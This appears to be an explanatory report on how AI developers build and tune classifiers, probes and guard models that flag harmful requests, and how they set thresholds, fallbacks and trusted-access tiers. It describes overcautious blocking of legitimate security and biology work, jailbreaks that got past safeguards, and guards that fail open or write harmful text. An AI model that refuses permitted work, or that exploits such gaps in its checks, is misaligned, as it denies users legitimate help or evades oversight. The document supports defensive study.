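If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is still low, at −3.25. If most tokens score 8, the average rises well above 0. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. Long windows presumably do worse because they dilute a short harmful passage. In use, the system keeps an exponential moving average instead. It mixes each new logit into one running number, so older tokens gradually lose influence and the last 16 scores don't have to be stored.

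### Why one false alarm costs so much

When a flag stops a streamed answer, the user loses the rest of it. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a flag, a 2,000-token answer would have an 18% chance of being cut short. Real scores on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but a long answer still creates many chances for a false alarm.

The training labels create a related problem because each one covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation, after which only one turns to something dangerous. If training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to score the shared opening at 0.5, because half of the exchanges that contain it are labeled "harmful".

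Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

L = Σₜ wₜ × ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The ordinary penalty at token t, ℓₜ, is −ln σ(z̄ₜ) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − σ(z̄ₜ)) if it is harmless. The weights wₜ sum to 1. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A very small τ would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very large τ would weight all tokens almost equally.

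If an exchange has three scored positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 4, the probe flags only the last position.

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the alarm is right) | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless (the alarm is false) | 1.35 | 4.02 |

Equal weights penalize the probe more for the exchange it handled correctly, because it gave low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation. With softmax weights, that opening hardly counts, and the one false alarm accounts for most of the penalty on the harmless exchange. This matches deployment, where one confident mistake is enough to end an answer. In the researchers' tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

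### Training examples from a written constitution

The probe and the classifiers both need many labelled examples, but ordinary conversations rarely concern subjects such as nerve agents. Anthropic therefore generates synthetic examples with a method from an earlier paper by its researchers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a constitution, a document that describes in ordinary language which kinds of content the classifier should permit and which it should restrict. A language model then writes requests and answers of each kind. The developer knows which kind the model was writing, so each example already has a label.

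The developer can change what the detector restricts by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining, without having to relabel old conversations by hand. Anthropic's August 2026 revision of the Fable 5 biology classifier also began with the rules.

But the classifier learns from the examples and never applies the document. If the constitution permits vaccine production but the generated examples include little about it, the classifier may treat a vaccine question like the weapons questions it resembles. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating examples aimed at the intended boundary and using data that looks more like real traffic. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) took a similar approach with a small Russian and English detector, pairing each harmful training example with a harmless one from the same field where they could. Their Russian test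 sets contain similar pairs, such as drugs with pharmacology and fascism with the history of fascism. Without such pairs, a detector can score well in training by learning to flag certain topics.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on graded scores from a larger classifier instead of the original yes-or-no labels, but the two worked about equally well. Using more than about a quarter of the examples didn't improve the probe.

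### Judging an answer together with its question

A detector given only the question has to predict what the model will write. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 2 on automatically generated attack prompts, without the model's answers. It caught only 71.6% of the prompts from one of the generators. When a detector is given only the answer, it can lack the context needed to classify it. A list of quantities, temperatures and times could be a bread recipe or instructions for making something dangerous, and the question may be the only way to tell.

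Anthropic's older system had both weaknesses, because one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges the prompt and answer together, which they call an exchange classifier. They found that requests that had passed the prompt check often became recognisable once the model started to respond. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often per query as in the older one. Some of that improvement may be because the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the older system did.

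A detector that waits for the complete answer adds delay, and the developer pays for the whole answer even if the detector blocks it. The exchange classifier avoids much of this delay and expense by checking batches of tokens as they arrive and reusing its earlier computation. But the user may see the beginning of an answer before the system stops it.

Cai and colleagues propose having small models draft several answers to a prompt, then having an existing guard judge the prompt and drafts together. This gives the guard some of the benefit of seeing the answer before the main model has written one. It can work because prompts that overcome a large model's training often overcome a small model's too. The method reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with checking the prompt alone. Compared with checking the real answer, it reduced them by an average of 17.4% and took 97% less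 time. All three methods were right on about 98% of harmless prompts. But the 17.4% average has a standard deviation of 44.7%, so using drafts probably missed more attacks than checking the real answer in some of the tests. A developer would have to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

### Why the first stage can be loose

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every exchange, and one that needs much more only on the exchanges the first one flags. The two stages can have very different thresholds because their mistakes have different consequences. If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the only consequence is a second check, but if it passes a harmful one, the second stage never checks it. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to flag nearly everything harmful, even if most of what it flags is harmless. In their first cascade, before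 they added the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their known attacks.

At the rates measured in December 2025, the probe would send about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges to the second classifier, and the system would flag about 50. If the system refused every exchange that the probe sent on, it would refuse 110 times as many.

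The researchers compared the computing cost of four systems, with the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 |

These figures show how much computation the detectors use relative to each other, not relative to the model they protect. Sharma and colleagues reported that their original detectors increased computation by 23%. If the baseline of 100 here represents a similar increase, the newest system adds a little under 1%.

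The last drop in the table, from 27.8 to 3.5, comes from replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe. In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier needed about a third as much compute as the larger one for the same traffic, and the larger one received about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the fraction falls to about 0.055. This is about an eightfold reduction, which matches the table. Part of the earlier drop, from 150 to 27.8, came from a newer second-stage classifier that cut compute threefold before any saving from the cascade.

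### Other ways to build a detector

OpenAI also uses a cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. A fast topic filter first decides whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which takes more compute to run, judges whether the content is dangerous. The topic filter doesn't have to recognise harmful intent, so it is easier to build and check. But it escalates all biology content, including homework about cells, so the reasoning model has more to process when a product has many biology users. Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges at the first stage and can let most of that homework through.

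Google sells detection as a separate service that works with any company's language model. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes filters for hate speech, dangerous content, attempts to manipulate the model and other categories. Developers choose whether each filter acts only on high confidence, on medium confidence and above, or on any suspicion. They can also run a filter in "inspect only" mode, which logs violations without blocking them, and Google recommends starting there. Model Armor checks each prompt and each response separately, without tracking the conversation, which is the same weakness that led Anthropic to replace its separate classifiers. Because it doesn't track the conversation, Google can process everything in memory and discard it afterwards unless the customer turns on logging.

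Developers can also download a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba have all released guard models. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 open guards, including their own, on 19 groups of tests. They compared 15 of these more closely, ranging from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and found typical response times of 14 to 243 milliseconds. Size did not reliably predict speed. One guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds, while another with 0.6 billion took 37.

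HiveTraceGuard-Pro was the fastest of the 15 models compared on speed and ranked third of the 35 compared on overall score. It wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless items in the tests and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. Both rates would probably be lower in a real product, because test sets contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic. No outside group has reproduced the comparison, and the researchers who ran it had used three of the 19 test groups while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro. When they left those three out, the model ranked fifth.

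Guards can also react to the form of a request. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in their normal form. It flagged 26.2% of harmless requests that researchers had rewritten as if they were typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake Russian speakers sometimes make.

### Guards that fail on new requests or answer them

A guard can do well on published tests but badly on requests that its developers haven't seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. The most accurate guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the published prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The published prompts may have been in its training data, or it may have learned to recognize their blunt style, which many of the new prompts lack because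 they sound like ordinary business or research requests. Young can't tell which. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were few new prompts and Young wrote them with ideas about what would get past a guard, but 57 percentage points is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that standard, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points on new prompts, from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a guard that is wrong about half the time is not much use, so developers need to look at accuracy on new prompts as well as the drop.

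Two guards, the same IBM model and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, sometimes answered the requests they were supposed to classify. Instead of a label, they produced text such as complete disinformation articles. This happened in 11.1% of the IBM model's responses and 13.6% of the NVIDIA model's. The percentages are approximate because Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand. Developers usually build guards from a general chat model, and Young suspects that safety training does not fully replace that model's tendency to answer.

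Young warns that such a guard becomes a source of harmful content. That would require an application to show the guard's output to the user, which most have no reason to do. In most products, the missing verdict is probably the bigger danger. If the software searches the output for the word "unsafe" and the guard has written an article instead, it may treat the request as safe. Developers can avoid this by treating any unexpected output as an error, or by using a detector that cannot write an answer. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's verdict depends only on whether the model gives "safe" or "unsafe" the higher score, and a linear probe outputs only a number.

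The prompt template around a request also affects a guard's accuracy. When Young tried seven templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by one percentage point. A developer who changes the template therefore needs to test the guard again.

### Content that the user did not type

A detector may correctly flag a piece of text but wrongly implicate the user, because someone else wrote it. For example, a passage in an attached document can make Claude switch models.

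Agents make this more likely because they fetch text on their own. On a Microsoft support forum, a developer posting as JDA reported that search results kept setting off Azure's violence filter in an agent built for professional use. Telling the agent to use clinical language helped only partly, since the instruction didn't change what the search returned. The complaint is unverified, but a Microsoft moderator replied in February 2026 that other developers had run into the same problem.

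Checking less text can let harmful material through. Google's integration of Model Armor with its Gemini models doesn't support screening prompts that contain uploaded documents, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. This prevents an attached article from causing a false alarm, but it leaves harmful material in an attachment unchecked unless the developer sends the document to Model Armor separately.

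A detector could make fewer of these mistakes if it were given the source of each passage. In an October 2024 version of *Content filtering*, Microsoft asked developers to put tags around documents in a prompt. Azure then checked the user's latest message for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and could check the tagged documents for hidden instructions to the model, so a violent news report inside the tags would not count as a violent request. The method depends on every developer tagging documents correctly.

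### When the detector is down

A detector can also become unavailable. The system must then either answer requests without a check (failing open) or refuse them until the detector returns (failing closed). If 10,000 requests arrive during an outage and 20 are harmful, a system that fails open answers the 20 harmful requests, while one that fails closed refuses the 9,980 legitimate ones.

Google's products differ in how they handle requests that its Model Armor filter can't screen. In the Gemini integration, the platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud warns that this can occasionally leave prompts and responses unscreened. However, if Model Armor is running but the developer's template of settings is missing from that region, the request fails. In Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*,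 which also uses Model Armor, the developer chooses whether the request continues unscreened or fails, and by default it fails.

According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, Azure's filter failed open, meaning that a request completed without filtering if the filter was down or too slow. The response carried the usual success code, and only an error message in one of its fields showed that no filtering had taken place. A developer who didn't look for that message would have treated an unchecked answer as a checked one. Google's Gemini integration has the same problem. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that an answer with no block signal doesn't prove that screening ran, and advises developers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

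Failing closed is easier to notice. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* documents a gateway that sits between an application and a language model and sends the text to Azure for checking. The gateway returns error 403 when the content breaks a rule. It returns error 503 when the call to Azure fails and the developer has disabled failing open, so the application can tell the user to try again later without accusing them of breaking a rule.

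The better choice depends on the detector's purpose. A few unchecked minutes matter little for a filter that catches rude language, but could matter a great deal for one that guards against help with biological weapons. A cascade also allows a compromise, in which the system relies on the probe's score until the second classifier returns. The probe runs as part of the main model, so a network fault that cuts off the classifier needn't affect it. More harmless science questions would probably fail while the classifier was unavailable.

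Cunningham and colleagues found bugs in their own infrastructure that let harmful requests through as effectively as a jailbreak. Such bugs are harder to notice than an outage, which is visible to someone who monitors the service. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal them, so the researchers recommend testing the whole path from the user's request to the final answer.

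## How the line between allowed and blocked requests is set

A detector can estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, but someone has to choose the probability above which requests are blocked. That choice depends on how bad it is to allow a harmful request compared with blocking a harmless one.

### A threshold from two costs

Let q be the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking a legitimate request costs c_FP, and answering a harmful one costs c_FN. If the system blocks, its average cost is (1 − q) × c_FP, because a block does damage only when the request was legitimate. If it answers, its average cost is q × c_FN. Blocking costs less when

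q × c_FN > (1 − q) × c_FP

Moving the terms with q to one side gives the threshold:

q > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

If a developer judges a missed harm to be 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is a 1/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.1%, chance of harm, so the system answers only when it is more than 99.9% sure that a request is harmless. It should block a request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful, even though 995 of every 1,000 such requests are legitimate. If a wrongful block counts as 1 unit of loss, answering that request has an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.995. The abstention rule has the same form, with error in place of harm.

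If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model that gives a legitimate user an answer worth three-quarters as much, a wrongful block loses 0.25 units of value instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 0.025%. But c_FN should count only the harm that the block prevents. If an attacker could get 99% of the help from the weaker model or from another company's product, the block prevents 10 units of harm instead of 1,000. If a wrongful block still loses 1 unit, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Much of the argument about where to set the line is about how much harm a block prevents.

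### Why developers can't just apply the formula

Catastrophic misuse is too rare for anyone to estimate its average harm from past cases. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic, but it gave no figure for the harm. Most harmful answers probably lead to no attack, since the person may give up, lack materials or get caught. The average harm from a harmful answer, c_FN, is therefore the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, and both are guesses.

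The harm from a wrongful block is also hard to measure because it varies so much. A student may lose a minute, while a hospital's security team in the middle of a break-in may lose far more. Users bear this harm, while strangers bear most of the harm from requests that are wrongly allowed. These uncertainties matter because the threshold is almost inversely proportional to the ratio between the two harms. If wrongly allowing a request does 100 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, the threshold is about 1%. At 10,000 times, it is 0.01%.

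A developer can instead start with a proposed threshold and work out how much worse a missed harm must be than a wrongful block to justify it. In the earlier invented example, lowering the detector's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 caught six more harmful requests and restricted 220 more legitimate ones. That change is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than 220/6, or about 37, times as bad as a wrongful block. People may find it easier to say whether they accept that trade-off than to choose a ratio themselves.

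The formula also needs a true probability, and a detector's raw score usually isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that mixture. In live traffic, only 20 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. A raw score of 0.5 means that the text fits both groups equally well, so the real chance of harm in live traffic is still 0.2%. For a raw score s, the real odds of harm are

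s/(1 − s) × 20/9,980

Setting these odds to 1/1,000 gives the right cutoff for this detector, s ≈ 0.33. A developer who instead compared the raw score with 0.001 would block requests whose real chance of harm is as low as 2 in a million.

Correcting these scores with labelled data is harder than correcting confidence scores. Among 5,000 requests with a real 0.1% probability of being harmful, a developer should expect about five harmful requests, too few for a precise estimate. Attackers also reword their requests until the scores are low, so a correction that works on ordinary traffic can understate the danger of a deliberate attack.

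### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Developers can sort requests into categories and decide how to treat each one instead of setting a numerical threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
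| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Installing security patches | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The prohibited category covers activities that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading security software, but prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, but debugging malware is prohibited, so a classifier has to separate the two even though both may involve the same file.

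Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work as part of their ordinary jobs. According to Anthropic, whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a request rarely proves who the requester is or what they are authorised to do, so a better classifier could prevent only some of the wrongful blocks on legitimate requests.

Anthropic classes finding a software vulnerability as high-risk dual use if other widely available models would miss it, and as low-risk dual use if they could also find it. The same request can therefore change category when another company releases a better model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If an attacker had tricked a model into finding it before then, the model would have added a great deal to the attacker's abilities. Today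 the same output would add nothing, because every scanner detects it.

A developer can also decide to change the categories. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow vulnerability discovery but continued to redirect exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's coding tool should expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from the new rule, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

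### The safety margin

A safety margin is the set of requests that a developer blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get past the classifier, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The cost formula also leads to a margin, since nearly every request just above a 0.1% threshold is harmless. A wide margin also allows for the detector's errors, because the system still blocks a harmful request that scores somewhat too low.

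The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks for the same reason. Suppose requests are rated for harm from 0 to 10, seriously harmful ones start at 7, and a jailbreak makes any request look 2 points safer than it is. If the classifier blocks at 7, the jailbreak lets through requests whose true harm is below 9. If the classifier blocks at 4, it lets through only those below 6, none of them seriously harmful. A jailbreak that made requests look 6 points safer would still let almost everything through.

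Amazon researchers reported what Anthropic classes as a minor jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

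The report still prompted the US government to impose export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When a jailbreak gets past a block, outsiders can't easily tell whether it reached anything dangerous. A developer with a wide margin may face pressure to defend all of it, including parts it considers harmless.

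### Why the line differs between models

Anthropic's models differ in several ways. For example, the virology question causes a fallback on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5. The table compares the models in three fields, using Anthropic's help pages for Fable 5 and for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

| Field | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Dual-use requests go to Opus 5 | No fallback | Dual-use requests go to Opus 5 |
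| Cybersecurity | Offensive techniques go to Opus 4.8, with high fallback rates | Higher-risk offensive requests go to Opus 4.8 | Same as Opus 5 |
| Frontier model development | A narrow set of tasks goes to an Opus model | No fallback | A similar small set goes to Opus 5 |

The restricted tasks in frontier model development include designing specialised AI chips and writing low-level code for some of those chips. Requests for ordinary machine learning work should pass.

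Anthropic attributes the differences to the models' capabilities. A more capable model can add more to what an attacker could already do, which raises c_FN in the cost formula and lowers the threshold. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user help unavailable elsewhere. Opus 5 is weaker at long research projects, so its biology safeguards are similar to those of the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 improved enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

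Capability is probably also why different fields have different fallback models. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity restrictions, so a cybersecurity request sent to it might just fall back again to Opus 4.8.

The argument depends on the accuracy of the capability tests behind it. A developer that underestimates a model's capabilities will set the threshold too high for the harm the model could do. If the developer overestimates them, users lose answers for no benefit.

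A developer can also limit what a model is able to do. Help Net Security reports that while training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. Both models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas. This approach can't wrongly flag a request, but it also can't make an exception for a trusted researcher, because the model lacks the extra skill. A classifier may still be needed, since Anthropic also restricts some of this work on Opus 5.5.

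### Trusted access as a second threshold

OpenAI began a trusted access pilot in February 2026 because the purpose of a cybersecurity request is often unclear. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the code or attack it. Checking the user provides evidence of their purpose beyond the wording of the request.

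Trusted access can be justified even if the harm from answering a harmful request or refusing a legitimate one is the same for verified users as for everyone else. Suppose that the wording of an exploit request is ten times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. If 0.2% of the public's requests are harmful, a request from the public with this wording has about a 2% chance of being harmful, far above the 0.1% threshold. If only 1 in 100,000 requests from verified testers is harmful, the chance for a tester's request with the same wording is about 0.01%, so the system should answer. The acceptable probability of harm is the same for both groups, but the system can set a higher detector score for blocking verified users' requests.

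Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which apply to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a description of the security work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of security testing expertise, such as certifications or an accreditation |
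| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems, and an in-depth review with the US government |

Organisations must also attest to their security. For Defense Access, they need multi-factor authentication and must replace API keys at least every seven days. The higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices. These rules presumably guard against theft, since anyone who steals a verified account gets its looser threshold.

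An organisation that proves its identity may still be refused access. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest applicant could therefore be refused because of where it operates or who its customers are.

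In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The cost formula may explain why, since even a trusted user's low probability of misuse can exceed the threshold when the possible harm is large and the legitimate value is small. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake from work that their tier allows.

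Gaining access in one field does not change the restrictions in others. A penetration tester in the cybersecurity programme still faces the same biology safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens biology restrictions for professional research but keeps other safeguards in place.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol that can block legitimate defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists malware analysis, incident response and checking patches among the work covered. Daybreak Red also offers specialist models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained partly to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. Removing a classifier doesn't stop the model itself from refusing,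 so users who need those answers need a differently trained model.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* limits approval for Blue to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and requires separate approval for Red. The February pilot's rules barred even trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorised tests. The newer GPT-6 Cyber goes first to Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training covers which systems the model may attack as well as which techniques it will use.

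Developers can also give users a model's results without direct access to the model. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, uses Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in a customer's code and returns descriptions and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky because a user who receives only a patch cannot ask for an exploit. Claude Security helps a company secure its own code, but a penetration tester who needs to demonstrate an attack still needs direct access to the model.

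### The objection from defenders

Defenders and attackers study the same techniques, so a broad category of blocked requests can cover both. After Fable 5 launched, Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, reported that asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic later listed secure coding as benign, so that block was either a mistake or part of the safety margin. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also describes high refusal rates for defenders across frontier models.

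The objection applies to both numbers in the formula. If a block delays a security fix and an attacker exploits the flaw in the meantime, the wrongful block does far more harm than a lost answer would. And if attackers can use other models, the block prevents less harm. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report in which some researchers made this argument about the limits on Daybreak Blue. They said attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the guardrails removed. Both corrections raise the threshold, but the second depends on how closely those models match the restricted ones. Anthropic predicted in 2026 that other companies could release models in the same class with fewer protections within six to twelve months.

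Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, but argues that the alternative was a later release. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For biology, Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

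This is a good argument for launching. Programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner, and biologists who got answers from an Opus model were in much the same position as if Anthropic had waited. But the low average is a poor measure of how often security and biology professionals encountered the restrictions, because most sessions probably involved neither field.

The argument also weakens the longer the broad restrictions last. Anthropic has narrowed them, for example with the August biology update and the new rule on vulnerability discovery. But Help Net Security reported in November 2026, five months after Fable 5's launch, that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks. By then, professionals relied mainly on the verification programmes for fuller access.

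Those programmes can approve applicants quickly. In the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Red Team Access is open only to organisations, so an independent researcher whose work requires exploit development can't apply for it.

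## What the system does once triggered and how the restriction ends

A security professional whose request crosses the threshold may be refused one answer or lose their account, depending on the response the developer set for that trigger. The table lists these responses from narrowest to widest.

| Response | What the user keeps | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | The same model and a general explanation | The details that would make the answer dangerous |
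| Block | The conversation and the chance to ask something else | The answer |
| Fallback | An answer | The stronger model's quality, often for later turns too |
| Tools removed | The model's own knowledge and writing | Live web access or actions in other software |
| Age-based mode | Most everyday uses | Certain subjects and kinds of role play |
| Paused agent session | The work finished so far | Time, until someone approves the next step |
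| Suspended access | Other models, if the suspension covers only some | The restricted models, or in a full ban the account and its history |

### Partial answers and blocks

Developers have often trained models to judge a request and then either answer it in full or decline. This suits dual-use questions badly, because a general explanation may be harmless while a detailed one is dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with another method, which its researchers describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The training rates what the model writes instead of what the user seems to intend. Each answer gets a score for safety and a score for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

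reward = safety × helpfulness

Suppose someone asks how a type of explosive works. With invented scores, a complete recipe might get 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the general chemistry and the safety rules, without quantities, might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. A refusal that offers a safe alternative also earns more than a bare one.

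OpenAI reported that, in its own comparisons, models trained this way gave more helpful answers than models trained to refuse, and safer ones, especially on dual-use prompts. It also reported that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The method works only when part of the request is safe to answer. Someone who asks for working ransomware has little use for an overview of how ransomware spreads, so a partial answer is little better than a refusal for them.

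A block withholds the whole answer but doesn't end the conversation or switch the model. With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI first runs an extra automated check on a suspicious request, which slows the answer. If the system can provide the answer safely, it continues after the check. Otherwise the user gets the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower request. For example, a request for help fixing a security flaw could leave out any exploit details the fix doesn't require. OpenAI warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

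Some blocks result from a developer's instructions, and the user cannot fix them. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. A developer can trigger this rule by accident with an output form that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field, or with similar wording in a tool description. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt, for instance by asking for a short explanation and the evidence behind the answer.

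### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Unlike users of the Claude app, developers who use the API have to ask for fallback in each request. If they don't, a classifier block ends the attempt.

Suppose a museum curator uses an application built on Opus 5.5 to write a wall text about smallpox, and the biology classifier fires. If the developer set the fallback option to "default", the API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for the category the classifier reported, which here is Opus 5. The API runs the request on that model and returns one response that names the model that answered. If the category has no recommended model, the refusal stands. Anthropic can change a recommendation without requiring developers to update their code.

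The outcome also depends on when the classifier fires and whether the application streams the answer, showing the text as the model produces it.

| When the classifier fires | Streamed answer | Answer delivered whole |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The curator waits slightly longer, then gets Opus 5's answer | The same |
| Partway through | The text already shown stays, and Opus 5 continues from it | The API drops the partial text, and Opus 5 starts afresh |

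When a wall text is streamed, Opus 5.5 might write the first three paragraphs and Opus 5 the last two, with a marker in the data where the models changed. If the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the answer is left unfinished after the first three paragraphs, and Anthropic advises discarding them.

The second model receives the conversation, but not everything the first model produced. If a streamed answer breaks off, the API passes on its text without the first model's reasoning or any tool call it had begun. Most fallback models can't use another model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the API drops that too. This hardly matters for a wall text. In a long coding task, Opus 5 might receive Opus 5.5's decision to rewrite a file without the reason for it, and would have to infer the reason from the text and the files.

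Streaming also weakens the protection a little, because the fallback limits only the part of the answer that the user hasn't yet seen.

Only a classifier block starts a fallback. If Opus 5.5 is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error. If Opus 5 is overloaded, or the customer has used up its request allowance for that model, the API returns the original refusal with a suggested model to try directly. Anthropic advises customers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model for the refusals they expect. Without it, a request from the curator that is answered at quiet times will be refused at busy ones, even though the rules haven't changed.

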